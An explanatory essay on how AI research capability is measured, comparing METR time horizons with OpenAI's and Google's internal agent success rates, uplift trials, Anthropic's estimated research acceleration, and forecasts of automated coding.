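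Forecasting needs no judge because events determine the answers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of professional forecasters with teams of AI bots.

A statistical tie between a team of professional forecasters and a team of bots means that the comparison didn't detect a difference, but either team could still be slightly better. The result applies only to the teams. Combining forecasts cancels out some individual errors, so the average professional and the average bot would probably each do worse than their team. If organisers choose the best bots by their scores on the same questions used in the comparison, some will make the team through luck. Choosing them by their results on earlier questions avoids this.

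### What should a report say about its human baseline?

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how companies report tests of dangerous AI capabilities. They consulted 23 experts and wrote the standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but say many of its requirements also apply to areas such as AI self-improvement.

McCaslin and colleagues say a report with a human baseline should describe the participants, how researchers recruited them, and how researchers got them to perform well. It should also give the human results and explain how the human test differed from the AI's. A report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues object to reports that call a model "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise, and they cite a 2025 position paper by Kevin Wei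 and colleagues. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and argued that many were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support a comparison with AI. Their own checklist covers how to design and run a baseline as well as how to report it.

The four items on human baselines from McCaslin and colleagues can be applied to the research-taste test:

| What the report should give | What the main text of *TasteVal* gives |
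|---|---|
| The people and their recruitment | Number, relevant experience and some recent employers, but not how they were found or selected |
| Human results | The best attempt on each task, which defines a score of 1 |
| Differences from the AI test | Paid reading beforehand, no AI help with research decisions, and the best attempt instead of an average |
| How people were helped to perform well | 4 to 16 hours of paid preparation and pay at $119 an hour |

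This is better documentation than most "PhD-level" claims about GPQA had. Readers know what the experts could use, how long they had and how the mark was set. The human results are the weakest item, because a best score alone doesn't show how much experts differ. The confidence intervals come from resampling tasks and attempts, so they can't show how far the mark would have moved if Jaffe and Sherburn had hired a stronger or weaker group.

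A report can meet every requirement in the standard and still have a poor baseline. McCaslin and colleagues say that they assess the quality of reporting, so a company that compared its model with two tired students could get full marks by describing them accurately, although readers would then know to ignore the comparison.

For the research-taste test, it would help a lot to know each model's multiplier against the average human attempt as well as the best. Jaffe and Sherburn could calculate this from data they already have, since at least two people attempted every task.

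## Do benchmark hours match hours of real research work?

A model with a 27-hour time horizon, the longest METR has reported, should complete 85–90% of three-hour tasks if its success curve is about as steep as those of the models METR studied in 2025. OpenAI reports a much lower success rate on the jobs its researchers give its agents. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that in October the agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours.

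### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two bands of task length:

| Estimated human time | Completed without intervention, March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These percentages can be turned into approximate time horizons. Suppose every task in a band has the band's middle length on a logarithmic scale, which is about 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 for the second. A logistic curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through those two points, gives:

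| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

October's 50% horizon is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. It had been doubling about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because success rates rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. Neither band includes tasks as short as the 80% horizon, so the 80% figures are extrapolations.

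Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. On October's curve, a drop that large corresponds to a task becoming almost 40 times longer. Task length may explain part of the gap, since monitoring jobs could be shorter on average.

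The summary of Udinmwen's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half …* (2026) took the 25% to mean that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". That goes too far, because an agent that finishes the job after one correction from a researcher hasn't succeeded alone but hasn't necessarily failed.

### How OpenAI judged length and success

OpenAI sorted these tasks by an estimate of how long a human would need, and nobody timed people doing them. In its September report, OpenAI explained that it used an *agentic classifier*, an AI agent that examines the record of a task and judges how it went. OpenAI left out tasks if it couldn't find a true outcome or the classifier was unsure. The November report used an updated method, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with September's.

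Leaving out uncertain cases probably raises the success rate. If a researcher asks an agent to fix a crashing program, you can usually tell from the log whether the crash went away. If the researcher asks it to work out why a new training method isn't helping, there may be no clear outcome in the log, and agents are probably worse at that kind of job.

A result can also look finished and later turn out to be wrong. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). A classifier run only on the day of release might have counted all seventeen as successes.

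More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report had involved an intervention. If agents finished 20% of such tasks alone, for example, they finished more than 40% when people were allowed to help. The November figures don't measure how useful agents are to a researcher who checks on them every hour.

A researcher may intervene because they left something out of the request or changed their mind after seeing the first results, rather than because the agent made a mistake. METR writes its instructions in advance and tries to include everything necessary, so its agents rarely need that kind of help.

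Fortune confused agent time with human time when it reported that the September finding covered tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours". OpenAI had sorted the tasks by estimated human time, so an agent might have needed only forty minutes for one of them.

### Researchers choose what to delegate

METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers decide each day which tasks to give a model. OpenAI cautioned that those choices may have changed between March and October, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure capability alone.

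Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of inference coding jobs, and these rates stay fixed. If monitoring makes up 30% of the jobs researchers delegate and inference coding makes up the rest, the overall success rate is 41%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise monitoring's share to 60%, the overall rate rises to 57%. The agents would appear to have improved by 16 percentage points, when the whole increase came from the change in what researchers delegate.

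The bias can also go the other way. A researcher who trusts agents more will start giving them harder jobs, and the September report said researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting by length removes some of this effect, but a three-hour task in October could still be much harder than a three-hour task in March. Trying an agent also takes the researcher very little time, so it can make sense to hand over a job with a one-in-five chance of success, even though such a job would lower the success rate.

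People mostly keep the work they think agents can't do, so the 46% is probably higher than the rate agents would achieve on a random sample of all two-to-four-hour tasks in OpenAI's research. I find it harder to say whether changes in delegation have made the improvement since March look larger or smaller than it was.

### Naam's comparison

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, was already sceptical of AI improving itself. After OpenAI's November report, he compared the success of agents inside companies with what benchmarks would suggest. He found that at 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times as long.

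Google's internal data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes how Google built and tested the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the card as updated on 13 October 2026. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 12 minutes at OpenAI. Because the two results are close, OpenAI's low figure is less likely to be a quirk of its classifier.

The 12-minute horizon also roughly matches the 16 minutes from the two-band curve above. But a horizon this short depends heavily on the curve's shape for short tasks, which the two published bands don't cover.

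The benchmark horizons are Naam's estimates of what METR would be expected to find, converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The ratios of 33 and 41 are "model-matched", meaning that each uses an index score and internal data from the same model. Multiplying the internal horizons by these ratios gives expected 80% horizons of a little over six hours.

METR's own results provide a check on Naam's ratio of 33. If the best public model's 50% horizon is 27 hours and its 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as in METR's original study, the 80% horizon is between 4.5 and 6.8 hours, or 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. However, Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons differed by a factor of almost eleven, and at that ratio the 80% horizon would be only about 12 times OpenAI's figure. Naam's ratio is therefore near the top of a plausible range, but the gap is large even without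 the index.

Naam's largest ratios are less reliable. He also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. If this is an 80% horizon, like the figures he divides it by, the same model's 50% horizon should be over 100 hours, about four times what METR reported for public models in November. Either the conversion from the index gives too high a figure, or the estimate is for a model that METR's report didn't cover. The ratios also compare the best model from any company with the agents that OpenAI's and Google's staff were using, so they mix the gap between benchmarks and real work with the gap between companies.

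Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. The two-band curve shows the same slow growth at 80% but not at 50%, where the horizon more than doubled between March and October. His claim may be right about reliable work, but it is much weaker about progress in general.

### Do the two sides count the same hours?

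METR's human times come from skilled newcomers. OpenAI's bands refer to the time a human would need, and a classifier that reads an OpenAI researcher's request may well estimate how long an OpenAI researcher would take.

In METR's test on its own code, people who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, a task that takes an insider 2.2 hours would take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours. The internal 50% horizon would be about the same as METR's 27 hours, and Naam's 33-fold gap at 80% would shrink to a factor of between two and seven.

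That range comes from only four issues in one repository, and the classifier's estimates may not refer to insiders. But the difference in units could explain most of the gap, and readers can't interpret Naam's ratio without knowing whose hours OpenAI counted. Insiders' hours are still the relevant measure for OpenAI's managers.

### Three objections to Naam

One of three replies Naam lists to his own argument is that the Epoch Capabilities Index might be a poor measure for this purpose. It merges many benchmarks, some of them far from research work, and a small error in the score becomes a large error in hours because the conversion is exponential. This is a good reason to distrust the 26.7-hour figure, but a weaker reason to distrust the 33-fold ratio, since METR's direct measurements lead to a gap of 12 to 34 times.

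Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would be weak evidence about the best AI. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that Anthropic's scores on the index began rising about twice as fast in late 2025, and that they are now rising faster than OpenAI's. But OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, so Anthropic's might be the same effect of training reasoning models, arriving later.

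Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on work that researchers chose to delegate, so the two numbers don't show which company's agents are better.

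Anthropic's lead can't explain the model-matched ratios, because those compare each OpenAI or Google model with itself. To explain a factor of 33, the lead would also have to be about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's latest rate. No public evidence suggests a lead that large, and GPT-6 Astra scored slightly above Claude Fable 5.1 on the index. But Naam is right that outsiders can't check Anthropic's performance on real work. He notes that Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence from METR's report on the company.

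The most serious objection is that some of the jobs researchers delegate are impossible for anyone. The agent may lack access to a file it needs, or the researcher may have asked it to make an unworkable idea work. METR tries to find and repair faulty tasks before using them, but nobody does this for a researcher's daily requests.

A modest share of impossible tasks would have a large effect on the 80% horizon. Here is the two-band curve for October, recalculated for the tasks that could be done:

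| Share of tasks that nobody could complete | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 70%, and its 80% horizon on all tasks would be zero. Correcting for this would make the real 80% horizon nearly five times longer, which would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to about sevenfold.

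Nobody knows the true share. OpenAI could estimate it by having researchers do a random sample of the delegated tasks without agents and recording how long they took and how often they gave up. This would also show whether the classifier's hours are realistic. Until then, Naam is comparing AI on METR's tasks, where human times come from people who succeeded, with AI on tasks that have no human baseline.

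### What benchmark tasks leave out

There are still good reasons to expect agents to do worse on real work than on a benchmark. One is that real tasks have unwritten requirements. In 2026 METR asked the maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, the benchmark of software repairs. They would have rejected about half. Some changes ignored the project's conventions, some broke unrelated code, and others didn't fix the bug.

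If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers reject half of those changes, its success rate falls to 30%. If they rejected half at every task length, the model could never succeed more than half the time, so it would have no meaningful 50% horizon, however well it did on the tests.

The rejections in that study show what happens when agents work without intervention, which is also what OpenAI measured. The agents might have produced acceptable code if they had been able to revise it after a review, as human contributors normally do. The 27-hour horizon predicts success rates of 85–90% in OpenAI's shorter band and 77–83% in the longer one. Halving those rates gives about 44% and 40%, while OpenAI found 46% and 35%. The match is probably partly luck, since the models and tasks were different, but it suggests that unwritten requirements alone could produce a gap of roughly the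 observed size.

A change to the software that serves OpenAI's models also has to fit the existing code, including decisions whose reasons only a few engineers remember. Someone who has worked on the system for a year knows which shortcuts are safe. The difficulty of working with existing code may explain the low success rate for inference and serving, though OpenAI's figures don't establish the cause.

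Real research also often lacks an automatic scorer. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. The method is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Models are therefore trained most on the kind of task that benchmarks also favour. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

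Kwa and colleagues tried to measure some of these differences in 2025. They defined a task's *messiness* by 16 features they expected to make it harder for AI. A task is messier if, for example, mistakes can't be undone, each attempt uses up a limited resource, or it is hard to tell whether your actions caused a change. Models did worse on messier tasks than human completion times alone predicted.

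But agents improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. If that also holds for real research, benchmark hours overstate what agents can do at any given time, but not how fast they improve. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, which fits this reasonably well. However, the evidence on messiness comes from older models and from tasks that a program could still mark. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in work that is easy to check, so the gap could have widened since.

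## How many researchers is a group of AI agents worth?

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures only how long its agents ran. To convert that into a number of researchers, you would also need to know how much of the running time produced something useful, and how much faster research went as a result.

### What OpenAI counted

Jungco converts the figure into 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour day that a person works. A researcher could come close to that total by running three agents during office hours, or one agent day and night. The total includes subagents, which other agents launch to handle part of a job, so a single request can add several hours of agent time in one hour.

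The ratio is an average, and people use agents very unevenly. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while each of the top tenth used more than $7,000. If agents' running time is distributed at all like spending, the typical researcher has well under 3.1 agent-workdays a day.

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a researcher whose four agents run for a total of about 25 hours. In that time, they might produce five useful implementations of experiments, or three useful ones and two dead ends. Retries, debugging and abandoned approaches all add to the total running time. A better model could reduce that total while doing the same work, because it might finish in one hour a job that took its predecessor three.

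Running time is also a poor measure of how much human labour the agents replace. Agents usually work faster than people, so an hour of running time may replace a day of someone's work, but it may replace none if the agent fails. In a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while 99.9% of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic added that the two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because users interrupt Claude in practice.

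OpenAI reported some signs of useful output. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per person running them reached a record in August, although the company's computing power had also grown. The agents evidently took over some work that people used to do, but neither observation shows how many people that work would have needed.

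### Why ten agents don't replace ten researchers

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model stops improving halfway through training. The first test rules out faulty data and suggests a problem with the settings, the second narrows down which setting, and so on through ten tests that each take a day. Ten researchers couldn't finish this in one day, because nobody knows what the second test should be until the first has finished. They could test ten guesses at once, but that helps only if one of them is good.

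METR designs its tasks to be chains of this kind, so a 27-hour time horizon refers to 27 hours of connected human work. OpenAI's 24.8 agent-hours could be about 25 unrelated one-hour jobs. The two figures are close, but a company with many agents that can only handle one-hour jobs might still be unable to finish a three-day investigation.

Agents can complete a sequence of steps faster, as well as work in parallel. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that copies of an automated researcher could work around the clock and much faster than people, given enough computing power. That would speed up every step that consists of thinking or programming, but not the wait for a two-day training run.

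The chips also limit parallel work. If a company's chips can run a hundred experiments a week and researchers already keep them busy, agents that propose a thousand experiments will mostly lengthen the queue. They can still help by choosing better experiments or making each one use less computing power.

OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor", and its researchers seem to readily use whatever is available. In August, new security restrictions on its Astra models cut the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on them by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so OpenAI's researchers apparently had other experiments they wanted to run.

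People also have to decide what the agents should do and check their results. If checking a result takes half an hour, one person can check sixteen in an eight-hour day, which is fewer than 25 one-hour agent jobs would produce. The researcher then has to check only a sample, trust other agents to check, or give the agents longer jobs. Chan and colleagues expect human work to shift towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. They also note that faster automated researchers would produce more code and decisions for people to review.

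### The bottleneck formula

These constraints have a simple mathematical form, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. Let *s* be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *k* the factor by which it speeds up that share. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the part that AI doesn't affect still takes 1 − *s*, and the rest now takes *s*/*k*. Dividing the old time by the new total gives the speed-up.

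If a ten-week project has six weeks of programming and analysis and four weeks of planning, discussing and checking, *s* is 0.6. If AI makes the programming and analysis ten times faster, that part takes 0.6 weeks and the whole project takes 4.6 weeks, a speed-up of 2.2. If AI did that part instantly, the project would still take four weeks, a speed-up of 2.5.

| Share of work accelerated (*s*) | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
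|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

In the 4.6-week version of the project, planning, discussing and checking take 87% of the time, up from 40%. OpenAI's report predicts the same effect, with the least automatable tasks taking a growing share of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks.

The formula also shows why a large gain in one activity may speed up the whole job much less. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Even if writing code had become eight times as fast, an engineer who used to spend 40% of the day on it would finish the same mix of work only about 1.5 times as fast.

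A researcher with several projects can do better than 2.2, because agents can work on one project while the researcher plans another. Each project takes four weeks of the researcher's own time instead of ten, so in the long run they could finish 2.5 times as many projects as before. Agents do the other six weeks of work, and they wouldn't have to be especially fast. If an agent-workday were worth a human workday, 1.5 agent-workdays per human workday would be enough. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1, more than half of the agents' time would be surplus.

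Someone who expects AI to speed up research enormously can reply that *s* won't stay at 0.6, because people reorganise their work around whatever has become faster. If programming an experiment takes almost no time, a team can test all five of its ideas instead of discussing for a week which is best. Part of the planning then becomes work for agents. With *k* at 10, raising *s* from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the speed-up from 2.2 to 5.3, while infinitely fast agents with *s* still at 0.6 would increase it only to 2.5.

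There is some evidence that this reorganisation has begun. Agents at OpenAI mostly wrote research and infrastructure code in January, but by August they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Some open-source developers told METR that they now take on different types of tasks, ones that suit AI.

The reorganised work may be less valuable, though. If the team would have picked the best of its five ideas anyway, testing all five takes five times as many experiments and chips but produces hardly any more progress. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) therefore tried to separate "speed" uplift, the raw difference in how long tasks take, from "value" uplift, which depends on what workers, their teams or their managers would find valuable.

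Much of the disagreement is about how large *s* is and how fast it is growing, which companies could measure. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time. If agents kept improving and the hours researchers spent on planning and checking didn't fall, the bottleneck argument would look much stronger.

### Measuring uplift directly

Researchers can measure uplift instead of converting agents into people, comparing work done with AI to work done without it or with an older model. They still have to specify what went faster. An agent might halve the time it takes to write a test, which is a gain in speed on a task. The researcher using it might then complete 20% more projects in a year, which is a gain in output per researcher. The pace of progress, meaning how fast the company's models improve, might rise by only 10% because everyone's experiments are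 waiting for the same chips.

METR's best-known trial measured how AI affected the speed of experienced open-source developers. Between February and June 2025, the developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

There is good reason to be careful with surveys. A LessWrong post by wunan discusses figures from Anthropic, where heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 estimated their own uplift at a median of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The post quotes Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that these numbers were inflated.

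METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

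Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both intervals from the second trial include no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these results suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one said they avoided tasks that AI could do in two hours but that would take them twenty hours.

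Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take ten hours each without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't speed up the rest. AI then reduces the total from 100 hours to 75. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no uplift. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 between the trials, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand.

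Agents also made the time spent on a task harder to define. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some had difficulty saying how long a task had taken them. Some said that the quality of the finished work differed, for example in how much documentation they wrote. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. It was more confident about the direction, and its *Progress Report* (2026) said the data suggested that newer models speed developers up materially.

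METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, avoided several of these problems. All participants worked on speeding up the same script for fine-tuning a model, so nobody could hold back an awkward task. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so everyone had AI to work with. Each person had eight hours of active working time, not counting time spent waiting for agents to run.

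People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This speed-up is relative to an older model, so the gain over working without AI could be considerably larger. But the pilot covered only one task, which suits AI well because anyone can run the script and see whether it has become faster. If similar work took up 30% of a researcher's time, doing it 1.8 times as fast would speed up the whole job by only about 15%.

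The 1.8 also describes the time needed to reach a given result, and people who reach it early may not get much further. If most possible improvements to a script are easy to find, the two groups' final scripts could be almost equally fast.

An accidental experiment with Fable 5 found much less difference. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to the model, and for about two and a half weeks its users in Claude Code mostly had to go back to Opus 4.8. The rate at which projects accepted their code barely changed. Five model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable increase, although first adopting a coding agent had a much larger effect.

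Both results could be right. Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 used in the pilot, so the gap between the models was probably smaller, and some of the code accepted during those weeks may have been written earlier. The studies also measured different things. A better model can help someone finish a piece of code sooner, but someone still has to review it before the project accepts it. If reviewers are already busy, people can finish tasks faster without increasing the amount of code accepted.

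### How much faster is Anthropic's progress?

The pace of progress is harder to study from outside because the relevant data belong to the companies. METR got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

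METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), opens with the broader claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate doesn't cover everything a customer might want from a model, and METR was uncertain how it relates to wider real-world ability.

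The main measurement behind the estimate is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. "Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points per month. This measure of speed assumes that equal steps on the index are equal gains in ability, which Lewis disputes. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation.

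Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI, so working out AI's contribution requires estimating how much human researchers and additional computing power contributed (METR, 2026). Progress in capabilities is also a lagging measure, because it becomes visible only once a finished model has the new abilities. Today's agents may be speeding up research that won't appear in any index for months.

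METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration at Anthropic. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers saw "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since competitors could use a description of what makes research faster. But the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to estimate *s*.

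METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic said publicly and privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

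In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's estimates can be roughly converted into numbers of researchers. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace rises in proportion to the number of researchers, Anthropic would have needed 0.7 additional researchers per existing researcher to get the same effect. If researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work or compete for chips, so that the pace rises only with the square root of their number, it would have needed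 1.8. Using METR's 1.3 and 3 instead of the factor of two widens the range to 0.2–3.6 additional researchers per existing researcher.

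## How do these units enter forecasts of automated research, and which way do they mislead?

A forecast of automated research based on time horizons needs four numbers. Forecasters start with the best AI's horizon today and its doubling time. They then choose the horizon at which AI could do research without people, and an allowance for AI doing worse at real research than on METR's tasks. Together these give

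months to go = doubling time × log₂(required horizon × allowance / today's horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Going from 10-hour to 80-hour tasks takes three. If AI's horizon on real work is half its horizon on the test, the allowance is 2, which adds a fourth doubling.

### From 27 hours to a working year

Take the 27-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported. METR (2026) counts a working month as 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings away. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 6.2 doublings away. Here is how long each would take, and how the answer changes if the real-work horizon is a tenth as long or growth returns to one doubling every seven months:

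| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| 2.7 hours | 3.6 months | 21 months | 34 months |
| 27 hours | 7 months | 18 months | 43 months |
| 2.7 hours | 7 months | 42 months | 67 months |

This is an illustration, not a prediction. Nobody knows whether a horizon of a month or a year would be enough to automate research.

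If METR's horizon is ten times too long for real work, both dates move 12 months later, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings whatever the target. A slower growth rate delays distant targets more than near ones. Together, the two errors move the date when the horizon reaches a working year from autumn 2028 to the middle of 2032.

Published estimates of the allowance differ by more than a factor of ten. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that difference delays any forecast date by four to six months. The 33-fold gap that Naam calculated for OpenAI's agents at 80% reliability would delay it by 18 months.

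More importantly, they also disagree about whether the gap is growing. Redwood Research saw no sign of rapid growth, so its allowance is close to a fixed delay. Naam thinks the gap is widening every month, in which case the benchmark's doubling time doesn't apply to real work.

### What horizon would be enough?

The required horizon has the least evidence behind it. Today's horizon and the doubling time come from test results, and data from inside companies now give some idea of the allowance. But no AI has yet replaced a company's researchers, so no one has observed what horizon that takes.

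*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about how AI might automate its own development, is the best-known forecast to depend on such a guess. Its timeline model extended METR's trend until horizons seemed long enough for a "superhuman coder", so it used human time to predict when a level label would apply. The year in the title was then the forecasters' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and their medians were somewhat later.

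AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced that model in December 2025 and predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The new model's first milestone is the *automated coder*. An AI company reaches it when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original version used METR's horizons to estimate how capable an AI would have to be to reach this milestone.

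In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* why they now expected the automated coder sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he had cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

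He may have been right, but his reason was an impression of one AI model, not a measurement of how long a horizon automated coding requires. In February, the forecasting model's median for that horizon was about 125 years of human work, which is seven doublings above his new figure, or another two years at the latest rate. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed the required horizon among the method's "huge weaknesses" and doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder.

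It isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. In the note that gives the 167-hour month, METR asks whether such an AI could replace someone for three years with normal feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. METR's tasks at the time couldn't answer this question because they were all self-contained and involved no interaction with people.

Cotra makes a good case that the requirement could be far lower than a year. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but they can divide up a month-long software project, and they nearly always have to divide up one that takes years of labour. She suspects that many of these larger projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each.

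If that holds fully, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours in less than six months. But "consistently" requires more than a 50% chance of success, and METR originally found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% ones. At those ratios, the 80% horizon would reach 80 hours in 13 to 15 months.

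Cotra doubts that long projects can be fully divided into smaller tasks. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. Research is probably harder to divide than ordinary software, because each result changes what is worth trying next.

Her colleague Tom Cunningham proposed using the calendar time a large team would need instead of one person's working time. A project made of many independent pieces would then count as short. Team time would also be harder to measure, since METR would have to hire teams.

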